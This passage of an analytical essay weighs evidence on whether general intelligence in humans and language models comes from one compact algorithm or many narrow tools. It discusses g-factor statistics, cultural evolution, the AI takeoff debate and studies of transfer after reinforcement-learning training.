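The children beat the chimpanzees only on the social tests. If humans were born with a better general reasoning ability that was already working at two and a half, the children should have beaten them on the other tests too. The result suggests that children begin with an advantage in learning from others and use it to acquire their other abilities.

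There are other possible explanations. The experimenters were human, so the children, unlike the apes, were reading the gaze and intentions of their own species. Many of the apes were also adults, while the humans were very young children. And two groups can score equally on easy problems even when one has far more room to improve. Cantlon and Piantadosi add that learning by watching is more demanding than learning alone, because the learner can't control the pace. Low social scores might therefore partly reflect low capacity.

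Exposure to human culture isn't enough without a human brain. Kanzi, a bonobo that researchers trained to communicate, understood many spoken sentences, but his utterances were shorter than a two-year-old's.

Culture greatly reduces how much any one person has to work out. Much of the breadth that seemed to require a general algorithm in each person therefore comes from the narrow contributions of millions of people.

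But a rocket engineer still has to learn what others worked out, and the same person, raised elsewhere, could have learned to navigate by the stars or practise law. The ability to learn whatever a culture contains is itself very broad. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that even the cultural theories that include special inborn abilities for social learning rely heavily on general learning and memory. Culture therefore weakens the case for a compact algorithm that *solves* problems in every field, but it depends on a general way of *learning*, much of which apes may already have had.

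### Several modest changes together

Perhaps no single difference was decisive. According to the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, Laland and Seed's *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (2021) suggests that even if every human mental trait exists in some other animal, only humans may have the whole combination. The traits also affect one another, so the result can be more than their sum. For example, a better memory is more useful to an animal that can copy others, and copying is more useful when the animal's neighbours are skilled.

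When animals learn skills from one another, small improvements in copying accuracy can have large effects. Ngo cites modelling work on this by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about 10 individuals on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through about 20, and at 99% about 100. A modest gain in attention, patience or memory could therefore determine whether a group improves its techniques or keeps losing them.

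Of the three explanations, this one relies least on a compact algorithm, old or new. It still allows for one, because a general learning rule inherited from apes could be one of the traits that other changes made more useful. It is also the hardest to refute, since one can always add another trait to the combination.

Supporters of a common core sometimes describe something similar. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page about this dispute, quotes an argument that people must be solving the same subproblems in fields that look different. The quotation also attributes the human advantage to some unknown mixture of new algorithms, improved old ones, bigger brains and other resources. Many fields could share these subproblems even if people solved each one with a separate tool.

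### What selection was rewarding before humans

Christiano gives a reason not to infer too much from the suddenness of the human case. Selection on chimpanzees' ancestors didn't favour ability in science, technology or the accumulation of culture. Those abilities overlap only partly with what a chimpanzee needs, so simple changes that would have made an ape much better at them may have been available but not selected for. Once circumstances changed and selection began to favour those abilities, they could improve quickly.

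Christiano gives two reasons why natural selection might not have favored such useful changes. It can't favor a change for benefits that only distant descendants will receive, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation even when the group gains a lot. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness throughout development, so he expects AI to become useful more smoothly than apes did.

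Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He asked first why other animals lack advanced culture and gave rough probabilities for which explanation matters most:

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| It isn't much use until other mental skills are good enough | 40% |
| It would be useful, but selection doesn't reward it directly | 45% |
| It is too complex for them to evolve | 15% |

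Christiano's reply fits the second explanation best. Ngo's main objection to it is that chimpanzees help one another in other ways, even though selection acts mostly on individuals. Helping probably began among relatives and spread, and he saw no clear reason why a simple form of culture couldn't have begun and spread the same way.

Ngo also doubted that AI developers would avoid similar oversights. Researchers largely abandoned neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book criticizing them. He also asked whether we would have predicted, before seeing any example, that culture would be so valuable to chimpanzees. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will keep finding all the simple, powerful improvements to AI. If Christiano's reply needs both to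 be true and the two are independent, it has a 15% chance of being right. Ngo didn't combine the estimates this way, and he stressed that the discussion was very speculative.

In a written reply to Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that progress would look somewhat different if someone selected for generality directly. But he argued that evolution produced humans by adding fairly few genes to an animal whose existing genes had only ever had to work for an ape, and that this brought a great many fields within reach together. So a small change to an ape-like design can yield very wide ability, whatever selection was rewarding at the time.

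This is a fair point, because Christiano's reply explains why the change came late and fast, but not why such a broad ability was available to evolution. Yet all three explanations of the human difference involve a small change of the kind Yudkowsky describes. It could be 1.6 more rounds of cell division, a rise in copying accuracy from 90% to 95%, or several adjustments that help one another. Yudkowsky's sketch begins with perception, imagination, a stock of concepts, and memory for events and skills, all of which he attributes to chimpanzees, and then adds some ability to reflect. Only that last addition is small, and it depends on all the earlier abilities.

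### One case, observed by its own product

Only a species that can reason about its origins can ask why it became so capable, and any such species will be broadly competent, whether its brain contains a compact algorithm or a toolbox. In the calculation with Bayes' rule, breadth favoured a compact algorithm only because breadth was less likely under a toolbox. But if we count only species that can ask the question, breadth is certain under both accounts, so the rocket doesn't change the odds.

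One objection to this conclusion is that a compact algorithm might make intelligent species more common, in which case the existence of anyone who can ask the question is some evidence for it. Philosophers disagree about whether to count evidence in this way. Even those who do would need to know how often evolution produces a species like ours under each account, and nobody knows this because we have only one example.

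Evidence is safer to use when an observer could have lacked it. We could have asked the same questions even if the cortex never reorganised after blindness, or if brain damage always impaired every ability equally.

Other animals help for the same reason, because we would be here to study them whether or not they were clever. The ancestors of crows and apes separated more than 300 million years ago, and a crow's brain has no six-layered cortex. Yet Cantlon and Piantadosi report that crows and their relatives perform much like monkeys and apes on many tests, and attribute this to similarly dense neurons. Evolution therefore seems to have reached this level of flexibility at least twice, so that flexibility is less likely to depend on one very lucky accident. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* also questions how singular human intelligence is. But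 no crow has come close to human achievement, so crows are evidence about the abilities apes had before humans appeared, not about the later step to human intelligence.

We have only one lineage in which to study that step, and many of its traits changed together. Even six of them (bigger brains, language, better copying, skilled hands, longer childhoods and more cooperation) form 63 possible combinations, any of which might have been sufficient. To separate the traits' effects, we would need other species that had acquired some of them without the rest. The closest relatives that might have helped, such as the Neanderthals, had large brains and made complex tools, and they are extinct.

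## Why correlated abilities need not share one cause

Only one lineage led to humans, but we can compare billions of people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have since found this pattern in many populations and with many kinds of test.

These correlations can be summarized by a *general factor*, or *g*. Each person gets one score, a weighted sum of their test results, with the weights chosen to account for as much of the variation in all the results as possible. In humans, the factor usually accounts for around 40% of that variation, according to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017). The rest is specific to groups of related tests or to single tests. The factor is useful because it predicts school achievement and job performance better than specific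 abilities do.

These correlations need not have a single cause in the brain. Spearman proposed one, which he called mental energy, and later candidates include processing speed, working memory and brain size. Someone who already believes in a compact general algorithm could take *g* as a measure of how well each person's copy of it runs.

### Thomson's dice

Spearman's argument relied on more than positive correlations. If tests are correlated only because they all depend on one factor, and test *i* depends on it with strength *a*ᵢ, then the correlation between tests *i* and *j* is *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ. Any two columns of the correlation table are then proportional. The correlations between real test scores came close to this pattern, which Spearman took as proof of a general factor.

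Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced the pattern with dice. He invented ten "tests", each scored by adding up a particular set of dice, and let some dice count towards several tests. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and the rest towards no more than five. Throwing them all once gave the ten scores of one imaginary boy. Thomson and his students did this for a class of 36 boys, and the scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor. By Thomson's calculation, even a thousand boys wouldn't have been enough to distinguish his results from those produced by a real general factor. He still considered the existence of general ability "an entirely open question".

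Thomson had arranged those overlaps by hand, but in later work he left them to chance. Suppose a mind contains *N* small abilities that vary independently from person to person. One test draws on each ability with probability *p*₁, another with probability *p*₂, and a score is the sum of the abilities used. The tests use about *p*₁*N* and *p*₂*N* abilities and have about *p*₁*p*₂*N* in common. The expected correlation is the number in common divided by the geometric mean of the two totals:

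*r* = *p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* · *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

Suppose there are 1,000 abilities, and one test uses 640 of them (a share of 0.64) while another uses 360 (a share of 0.36). The two tests have about 230 abilities in common, so their correlation is about 0.48. Here are the expected correlations for four such tests.

| Test and its share of the abilities | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
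| A, 0.64 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| B, 0.49 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| C, 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |
| D, 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |

A single cause with strengths of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would give exactly the same table. The table also has Spearman's constant ratio, since 0.48/0.42 equals 0.40/0.35.

Under the toolbox account, the general factor can also be as large as the one found in humans. If ten tests each draw on a random half of the abilities, the correlation between any two tests is about 0.5, and one factor accounts for 55% of the variation. Only about one ability in a thousand contributes to all ten tests, and removing it would make almost no difference to anyone's scores. The account therefore predicts a strong general factor if the tools are useful for enough tasks.

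Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without. If every small ability can help with any test, Tredoux argues, each is already a piece of general ability, and Thomson has only divided Spearman's factor into parts. Tredoux is right that Thomson's result depends mostly on this assumption, because abilities confined to one kind of test would produce no correlation between different kinds. But the division matters here because a person can have any part without the others, and no single part is a mechanism that accounts for most of their performance. Tredoux also objects that something has to choose the abilities and combine their partial results. Thomson's model does not describe this composer.

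Other critics have pointed to evidence that fits the random version badly. Some very narrow tests depend strongly on *g*, although a narrow test should draw on few abilities. Brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas losing abilities that many tests use should do broad harm. Such impairments are less of a problem for a toolbox whose tools sit in particular places in the brain, and the patients who lost only their recognition of faces or only their recognition of objects suggest that some tools do.

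More test scores of the same kind won't show which of the two models is right. *Measuring mental capacity*, a modern comparison of the models, finds them "statistically indistinguishable" even though they imply very different things about how the brain works.

### Abilities that help one another grow

In Thomson's model, tests correlate because they use some of the same abilities. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, showed that abilities with nothing in common can also become correlated if they help one another develop. They compare a mind to a lake. Suppose lakes with clear water also tend to have more fish and more kinds of plant. This pattern doesn't require a single underlying cause, because clear water, plants and fish can help sustain one another.

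Their model, called mutualism, describes how each ability *x*ᵢ grows during childhood:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ_{*j*≠*i*} *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

The first part makes the ability grow quickly and then level off at *K*ᵢ, a limit set by factors such as the size of the relevant brain system. The constant *a*ᵢ sets how fast it grows. The second part adds the help the ability gets from the others, with *M*ᵢⱼ measuring how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. For example, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which let the child use memory more efficiently.

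Growth stops when

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ_{*j*≠*i*} *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

If there are only two abilities and both *M*s are 0.25, each ability ends up at its own limit plus a quarter of the other's final level. If the two limits vary independently and by equal amounts across people, the final levels correlate at 0.5/1.0625, or about 0.47. A psychologist who tested these people as adults would find a correlation about as strong as the one between Thomson's tests A and C, even though the two abilities had nothing in common when they started as children.

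If interactions during childhood create the general factor, it should strengthen as children grow. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with data from 5,200 people aged between two and a half and 90. The factor strengthened slightly until about age ten, but much of the increase seemed to come from differences in how many tests each age group took. The result counts against mutualism as the main explanation of *g*, though the paper stresses its own limitations. Even so, we can't infer a single cause from the correlations as long as other causes could produce them.

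### A general factor in mice

Burkart and colleagues reviewed attempts to find a general factor in other animals. In mice, it typically explains 30% to 40% of the variation across learning tasks, such as solving a maze, telling smells apart and avoiding something unpleasant. In a study of rhesus macaques, it explained 48%.

Such percentages need a baseline, because the best single summary of five tests accounts for at least 20% of the variation even if the tests are unrelated. One of the mouse studies used five learning tasks and found a factor that explained 38%, which is what would result if every pair of tasks had a correlation of only about 0.2. Another mouse study found no general factor.

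Burkart and colleagues accept that *g* in animals still needs validating as a measure of general intelligence, especially in primates. They think validation has progressed furthest in rodents, because a mouse's *g* also predicts its performance on separate reasoning tests. In one of these tests, the mouse has to work out what a new item means by ruling out the familiar ones.

In commentaries published with the article, several researchers argued that this was still the wrong kind of evidence. Arden and Zietsch (2017) put their main objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Kovacs and Conway (2017), in *The evolution of fluid intelligence meets formative g*, regard the general factor as a consequence of the correlations among tests, whereas Spearman regarded it as their common cause. Buskell (2017), in *Domains of generality*,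 objected that the article used several non-equivalent definitions of general intelligence.

In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make the most damaging criticism, that Burkart and colleagues confuse how specialised a mental process is with how test results vary between individuals. A process can be used in every task without causing any of that variation. If every computer in an office had the same processor but different software, every task would use the processor, but it would contribute nothing to the differences between machines, so no factor analysis of their performance would find it. Similarly, if all humans had equally good copies of a compact general algorithm, *g* would not reflect it. The presence or absence of a general factor is therefore weak evidence about whether such an algorithm exists.

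### One factor in language models

Researchers have applied the same statistics to AI, with language models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of mental tests. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied them to models from several large developers and compared the result with an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used a far larger collection of models from a public leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks.

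| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of what the factors explain together |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |

These factors are larger than the human one, but language models also differ from one another in ways that people don't. Suppose five tests cover five subjects, and every model answers each test from a separate store of facts. A developer with little money for training produces a model that learns 30% of each store, while two richer developers produce models that learn 60% and 90%. Scores on the five tests are then perfectly correlated, and one factor explains all the variation, although the stores share nothing.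 The common cause is the amount of training, which belongs to the search process, while the mechanisms the models learn are separate.

Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks, which fell to 0.48 after controlling for the models' parameter counts. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. That seems too strong, since size accounted for only about 47% of the variation in the factor, and a correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. When Kearns rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and the ceiling at 100%, the dominant factor split into three, accounting for 41%, 37% and 14% of the variation, even without controlling for size. So the number of factors depends partly on the units used to measure success.

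Parameter counts also leave out the training data. All these models learned from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers know which benchmarks their models will face. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight factors, and found that for seven of them extra parameters made little difference. High scores depended more on how well a model's training data and design matched the skill. (The researchers had set the number of factors at eight and used a method that tends to spread shared variation among them, so their result doesn't conflict with finding one large factor.)

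Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor has weakened. It explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. It explained 64% among still newer models, but that sample included only four. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers specialising. It might also come from the models getting closer to full marks, since their average score rose from 59% to 80%. Once all the models are good, they differ less in overall ability, so their individual quirks make up more of the remaining variation.

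Krakauer also looked at what remains after subtracting the factor. Scores on competition mathematics then correlate positively with scores on PhD-level science questions, as do scores on school arithmetic with scores on writing code, while most other pairs correlate negatively. Krakauer infers that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the method itself produces most of the negative correlation. All five tests count almost equally towards the factor, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average. Each model's five remainders must then add up to roughly zero, which makes their average correlation about −0.25 whatever the models are like. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two positive correlations may be real, but the negative ones are poor evidence of a trade-off.

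### Changing one part and watching the rest

Correlations can't separate these explanations, so researchers have to intervene. Burkart and colleagues' review describes two such experiments with mice. Mice that explore more tend to have higher *g*, but when researchers got young mice to explore more by exposing them to novelty, their *g* stayed the same. Training working memory did raise *g*, mostly by improving the ability to pay attention to one thing and ignore others.

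So attention is probably a shared cause of success on the mouse tests. But it needn't be a compact general algorithm, because it could help many separate mechanisms that do most of the processing, as extra memory in a computer helps many programs.

Damage that lowers performance on many tasks doesn't show that the tasks depend on one cause either. In Thomson's model, destroying a random tenth of the abilities lowers scores on all the tests. Stronger evidence would be a small, identifiable part whose removal ruins performance on many unlike tasks, when removing other parts of the same size does not. Researchers would then have to show that the part carries out the reasoning rather than just supplying something the reasoning needs.

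Timing could help distinguish a shared mechanism from mutualism. Improving a mechanism that two skills share should improve both at once. Under mutualism, improving one skill helps the other only gradually, as the other grows. In the example with two abilities, raising the first ability's limit by 10 points eventually raises that ability by about 10.7 points and the second by about 2.7, but the second hasn't improved on the first day.

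Experiments like these are hard to do on people because researchers may not cut up or retrain human brains at will. Kearns suggests doing them on language models, by altering the circuits that seem to produce an ability and seeing which scores change.

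## Transfer in models trained by trial and error

Kearns suggested altering the circuits of a language model. A simpler experiment is to train the model on one narrow kind of task and see which of its other scores change. Researchers can copy a network, reward one copy for playing Snake, and test both copies on geometry. They can repeat this with other rewards and networks, but they can't run such experiments on the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

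Training should produce gains almost everywhere if it builds a compact general algorithm, and patchier gains if it builds a toolbox. But a language model is an imperfect substitute for an ape, because it has been pretrained on text about nearly every subject before anyone rewards it for playing games. Reinforcement may therefore only bring out abilities it already had, which researchers call *elicitation*.

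### From games and puzzles to other problems

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, drew arcade games and puzzles as grids of text characters, so that a language model could play by naming its moves. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 100 of these tasks, and used the same recipe to train a second copy on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They then tested the three copies and the untrained model on 3,100 reasoning problems from a separate collection, Reasoning Gym. The untrained model got 56.0% right, the copy trained on programming 59.0%, the copy trained on mathematics 62.3% and the copy trained on games 63.5%.

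Three different kinds of practice improved scores on the same test, which suggests that they strengthened something shared. That shared factor could be as simple as a habit of working through a problem before answering. Further tests on competition mathematics and software repair were inconclusive. *Connect the Dots* (2026) similarly reports that practice in a single maze game somewhat improved a model's performance in settings it had never seen.

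An earlier experiment shows in more detail where such gains occur. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which reads both images and text, to name the best and worst next moves in 36,000 positions from Snake. As controls, they rewarded one copy for matching randomly chosen moves and trained another to imitate given answers. These are the average scores on three groups of questions with pictures.

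| Tests | Before training | Snake | Snake, random labels | Snake, by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.7% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 38.0% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 32.1% |
| Arithmetic with pictured blocks | 54.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% | 71.5% |

Training with random labels made little difference, so the gains depended on learning to play Snake well. But most of the improvement was on the blocks test. Other teams had trained copies of the same network on other problems, many of them mathematical, and four of those copies scored between 76% and 83% on that test. Since such different training led to similar scores, the network was probably already close to having the ability. On college-level questions from six disciplines, training on Snake raised the score only from 45.7% to 46.2%.

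The prompts also contained hints written by another language model, such as how to work out which apple is nearest. Without the hints, the average gain across the three groups was about 10 points instead of 13. A second game, about judging how far an object had turned, helped more with angles and lengths, while Snake helped more with coordinates. Results on seven Atari games were uneven, as one would expect from separate tools. Training on both games nearly doubled the model's total Atari score, but 70% of the increase came from Ms. Pacman, and the Breakout score fell from 9 to 0.

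In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests, six of them mathematical, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on the poker game alone raised it to 43.4%. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%, and practice against an opponent that moved at random made performance collapse. A model from Meta's Llama family gained only 2.0 points from the same three games.

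Three-card poker seems unlikely to teach a model anything useful for olympiad mathematics except a way of working. Liu and colleagues had another language model classify the transcripts. In those from late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78% of the games but only 28% of the mathematics solutions. Such habits could be parts of a composer, but they could equally be tools that suit both poker and algebra.

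Training on logic puzzles has led to very different amounts of transfer. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles in which the solver must work out, from the statements of three to seven characters, who always tells the truth and who always lies. The model's accuracy on puzzles with eight characters rose from 1% to 67%. Its scores also rose by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC, two American mathematics competitions, but these are relative gains, and a rise from 4% to 9% would also be a gain of 125%. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), a model that started at 44.5% on mathematics tests ended between 44.0% and 46.8%, depending on which of seven puzzle types it was trained on, and one type lowered its score slightly.

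### The same mathematics, opposite effects

Mathematics seems more likely than Snake to exercise a general mechanism. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared more than 20 models that were good at mathematics. Many showed no improvement in other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement transferred more of their gains to those subjects than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

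To check this, they trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. Reinforcement raised the average score on four other reasoning tests from 30% to 51%. About two-thirds of that gain came from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Copies trained by imitation reached about 69% on the same test, so the gain there is poor evidence that reinforcement has a special effect. The methods differed more on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Reinforcement raised the average on those tasks from 46% to 53%, while the two versions trained by imitation fell to 21% and 29%.

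In the most informative follow-up, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one from Google's Gemma family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but their performance on many other tasks changed in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved Qwen's programming without producing general gains. These results are evidence against the idea that training on mathematics strengthens a universal mechanism, because the effect of the same problems on other tasks depended on the model.

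How a model practises also affects transfer. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained with mathematics textbooks. A model that learned to look things up for itself improved at an unrelated search task. Models that practised mathematics with fixed retrieval did worse on that task than the untrained model. All the trained models got worse at carrying out procedures.

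*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) comes closer to testing a general world model. It trained a network to predict how a computer's command line would respond to commands, and the network's score rose by 14.2 points. Without further training, the network also improved at predicting what would happen in software projects (by 11.5 points), in searches (11.8) and in calls to other programs (5.0). The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. But the gains began within the first 10 training steps, which is hardly enough practice with command lines to teach a network how search engines behave. The network had probably learned to use knowledge it already had.

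### What the model could do before training

Some of these improvements may come only from how the answers are formatted. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives the example of a question about a runner's speed. The untrained model wrote in plain text that the answer was B. The trained model wrote B inside a box, as its training in mathematics had encouraged. The marking program looked only in boxes, so it missed the untrained model's answer.

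Lyu graded the same stored answers twice, once with programs copied from public code and once with a program that accepted a stated answer in either place. With the public programs, four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics showed an average gain of 22.5 points on general multiple-choice tests. With the fairer program, the gain was 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain came from a change of format. In a larger pair of models, trained by another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. The 82% figure therefore doesn't apply to every study, but researchers should check for the effect before treating a higher score as transfer. In an essay on seven papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised the related concern that some reported gains are measured against scores for the untrained model that are too low.

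In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen math model with rewards assigned at random, which carry no information about which answers are right. The model's score on a standard set of 500 problems still rose by 21.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

Their explanation is that the training algorithm clips each update to keep it from changing the model too much, and this clipping can make already common behaviors more common even when the rewards carry no information. This model often reasoned in computer code, which happened to work well for it.

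Other researchers attribute the gains from random rewards to leaked test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), in summarising the dispute, reports that the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the test problems after seeing the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with random rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. When the same Qwen model was trained on newly generated calculations in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

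Leaks can't fully explain the gains either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Llama improved on two kinds of puzzle with uninformative rewards, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mostly changes how varied a model's answers are. The cause remains disputed, but a model's score can clearly rise without the model learning anything new. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards to measure dormant ability. The Snake experiment did well by that standard, since its random labels brought out almost none. But correct rewards can also bring out existing abilities, so passing this control doesn't show that the model acquired a new one.

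### One attempt or a thousand

Another way to look for dormant ability is to let the untrained model try again and again. If it solves a problem on a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a test has two problems. The untrained model solves each of them on 1% of attempts. The trained model solves one on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% on average and the untrained model scores 1%. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the untrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

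Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the untrained models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the working for 25 school-level problems that the untrained model rarely solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't add new kinds.

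The training method gives a reason to expect this. In a common version, the model writes 16 answers to each problem, and training makes the better ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, there is no right answer to reinforce. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts gets at least one right answer in about 15% of these sets of 16, but a model that succeeds on 0.01% does so in only about 0.16%.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses this to reconcile the conflicting results. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve in 128 attempts only if pretraining had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's competence. Training had nothing to add on familiar tasks, and when tasks were too hard the model had no successes to learn from. Cheng and colleagues later found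 both effects in one Qwen model. After training on mathematics, it solved fewer 2024 AIME problems within 1,024 attempts, but its success rate on an unfamiliar planning task, with the same number of attempts, rose from 34% to 51%. *REASONING GYM* (2025) describes a model whose score on a group of games rose from zero to 3.3%, although a model that scores zero may still be able to succeed very rarely.

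The distinction between eliciting an ability and acquiring one may be less sharp than this debate suggests. A model that gets each step of a 20-step solution right 70% of the time completes the whole solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 97.5% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, and very occasionally the whole solution, but anyone who relied on it would say it had learned to solve the problem.

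Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods used in the answers. For each of 240 questions, they took 16 answers from before training and 16 from after. The average number of distinct methods fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the later answers used a method absent from the earlier 16. On one programming question, for instance, the untrained model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained one usually used a faster search. Sixteen answers are too few to show that a method is new, because a method the untrained model used 1% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 85% of the time.

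### Retraining the composer

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses with a model that looks very like a toolbox with a composer. They assume that a network has a fixed library of strategies and answers each problem in two stages, first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Training makes the strategies that succeeded in practice more likely on other problems with similar features. In the simplest case, after long training, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem becomes

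chance after training = *P*(favoured and works) / *P*(favoured)

Both probabilities on the right describe the model before training, and "favoured" means that the training problems gave the strategy the most support.

Suppose a network facing a new problem would write a program 50% of the time, use algebra 30% of the time and list the cases 20% of the time. Suppose also that training on mathematics eliminates listing and leaves the ratio of the other two methods unchanged. If only algebra works on the new problem, the network's chance of choosing the right method rises from 30% to 37.5% (30/80). If only listing works, that chance falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore help with one task and cause failure on another, and its effects can differ between a Gemma model and a Qwen model that initially favour different methods.

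This shows that narrow training can have broad effects without creating a general problem-solver or even a single new tool. Cheng and colleagues assumed a library of tools, so this doesn't show that networks contain one. If they do, the experiments so far suggest that networks combine the tools crudely, with biases that help on some tasks and hurt on others.

The experiments are also weak evidence for the original inference from narrow rewards to a general mechanism, because in all of them most of the network's breadth came from pretraining. Poker may have made Qwen better at mathematics, but Qwen had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics before the poker training began.

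### Learners that have never read anything

A learner that starts with random weights and sees no text avoids this problem. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used such learners to search for a better learning rule. People normally design the rule that turns rewards into changes in an agent's weights, but here a second network did that job. It took in the agent's outputs and the rewards that followed, and produced targets towards which gradient descent moved the agent. An outer loop then adjusted the second network so that the agents it trained would score higher, much as natural selection shapes how brains learn.

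The outer loop used 57 Atari games, and the finished rule beat every existing rule on them. New agents then used the same rule, unchanged, in games that had played no part in its discovery, and it did better than several of the best human-designed rules. A second rule, discovered using 103 environments, transferred even better.

This fits the short learning rule best of the four senses of "compact" set out earlier. The rule stays the same size no matter how many games agents learn with it, and the network that contains it is far smaller than a modern language model. But nobody could write the rule on a page, because it consists of learned weights. Engineers also supplied gradient descent and designed the agents.

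Only the discovered learning rule generalized across environments. Each agent learned its own game from scratch, so skill at one game never helped with another. DeepMind's programs after AlphaGo also learned each game separately using a shared method, but here a search process found that method. The discovered rule is therefore the clearest artificial case for the version of the argument in which selection finds a compact way of learning. The case is still modest because the unseen environments were mostly computer games with scores, which differ from Atari games much less than rockets differ from spears.

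Models that were not pretrained on text can also carry skills over between tasks, but not reliably. *One for All* (2026) describes networks that adapt to simulated control tasks from recent experience, without changing their weights. Training on one of four tasks, such as picking up an object and placing it, seemed to prepare a network for the other three. On a fifth task, pressing a button, those networks' errors grew out of control, and a network trained to press buttons did no better on the other four.

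### Famous theorems and ordinary work

By late 2026, the largest models had gone well beyond the tests in these experiments. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

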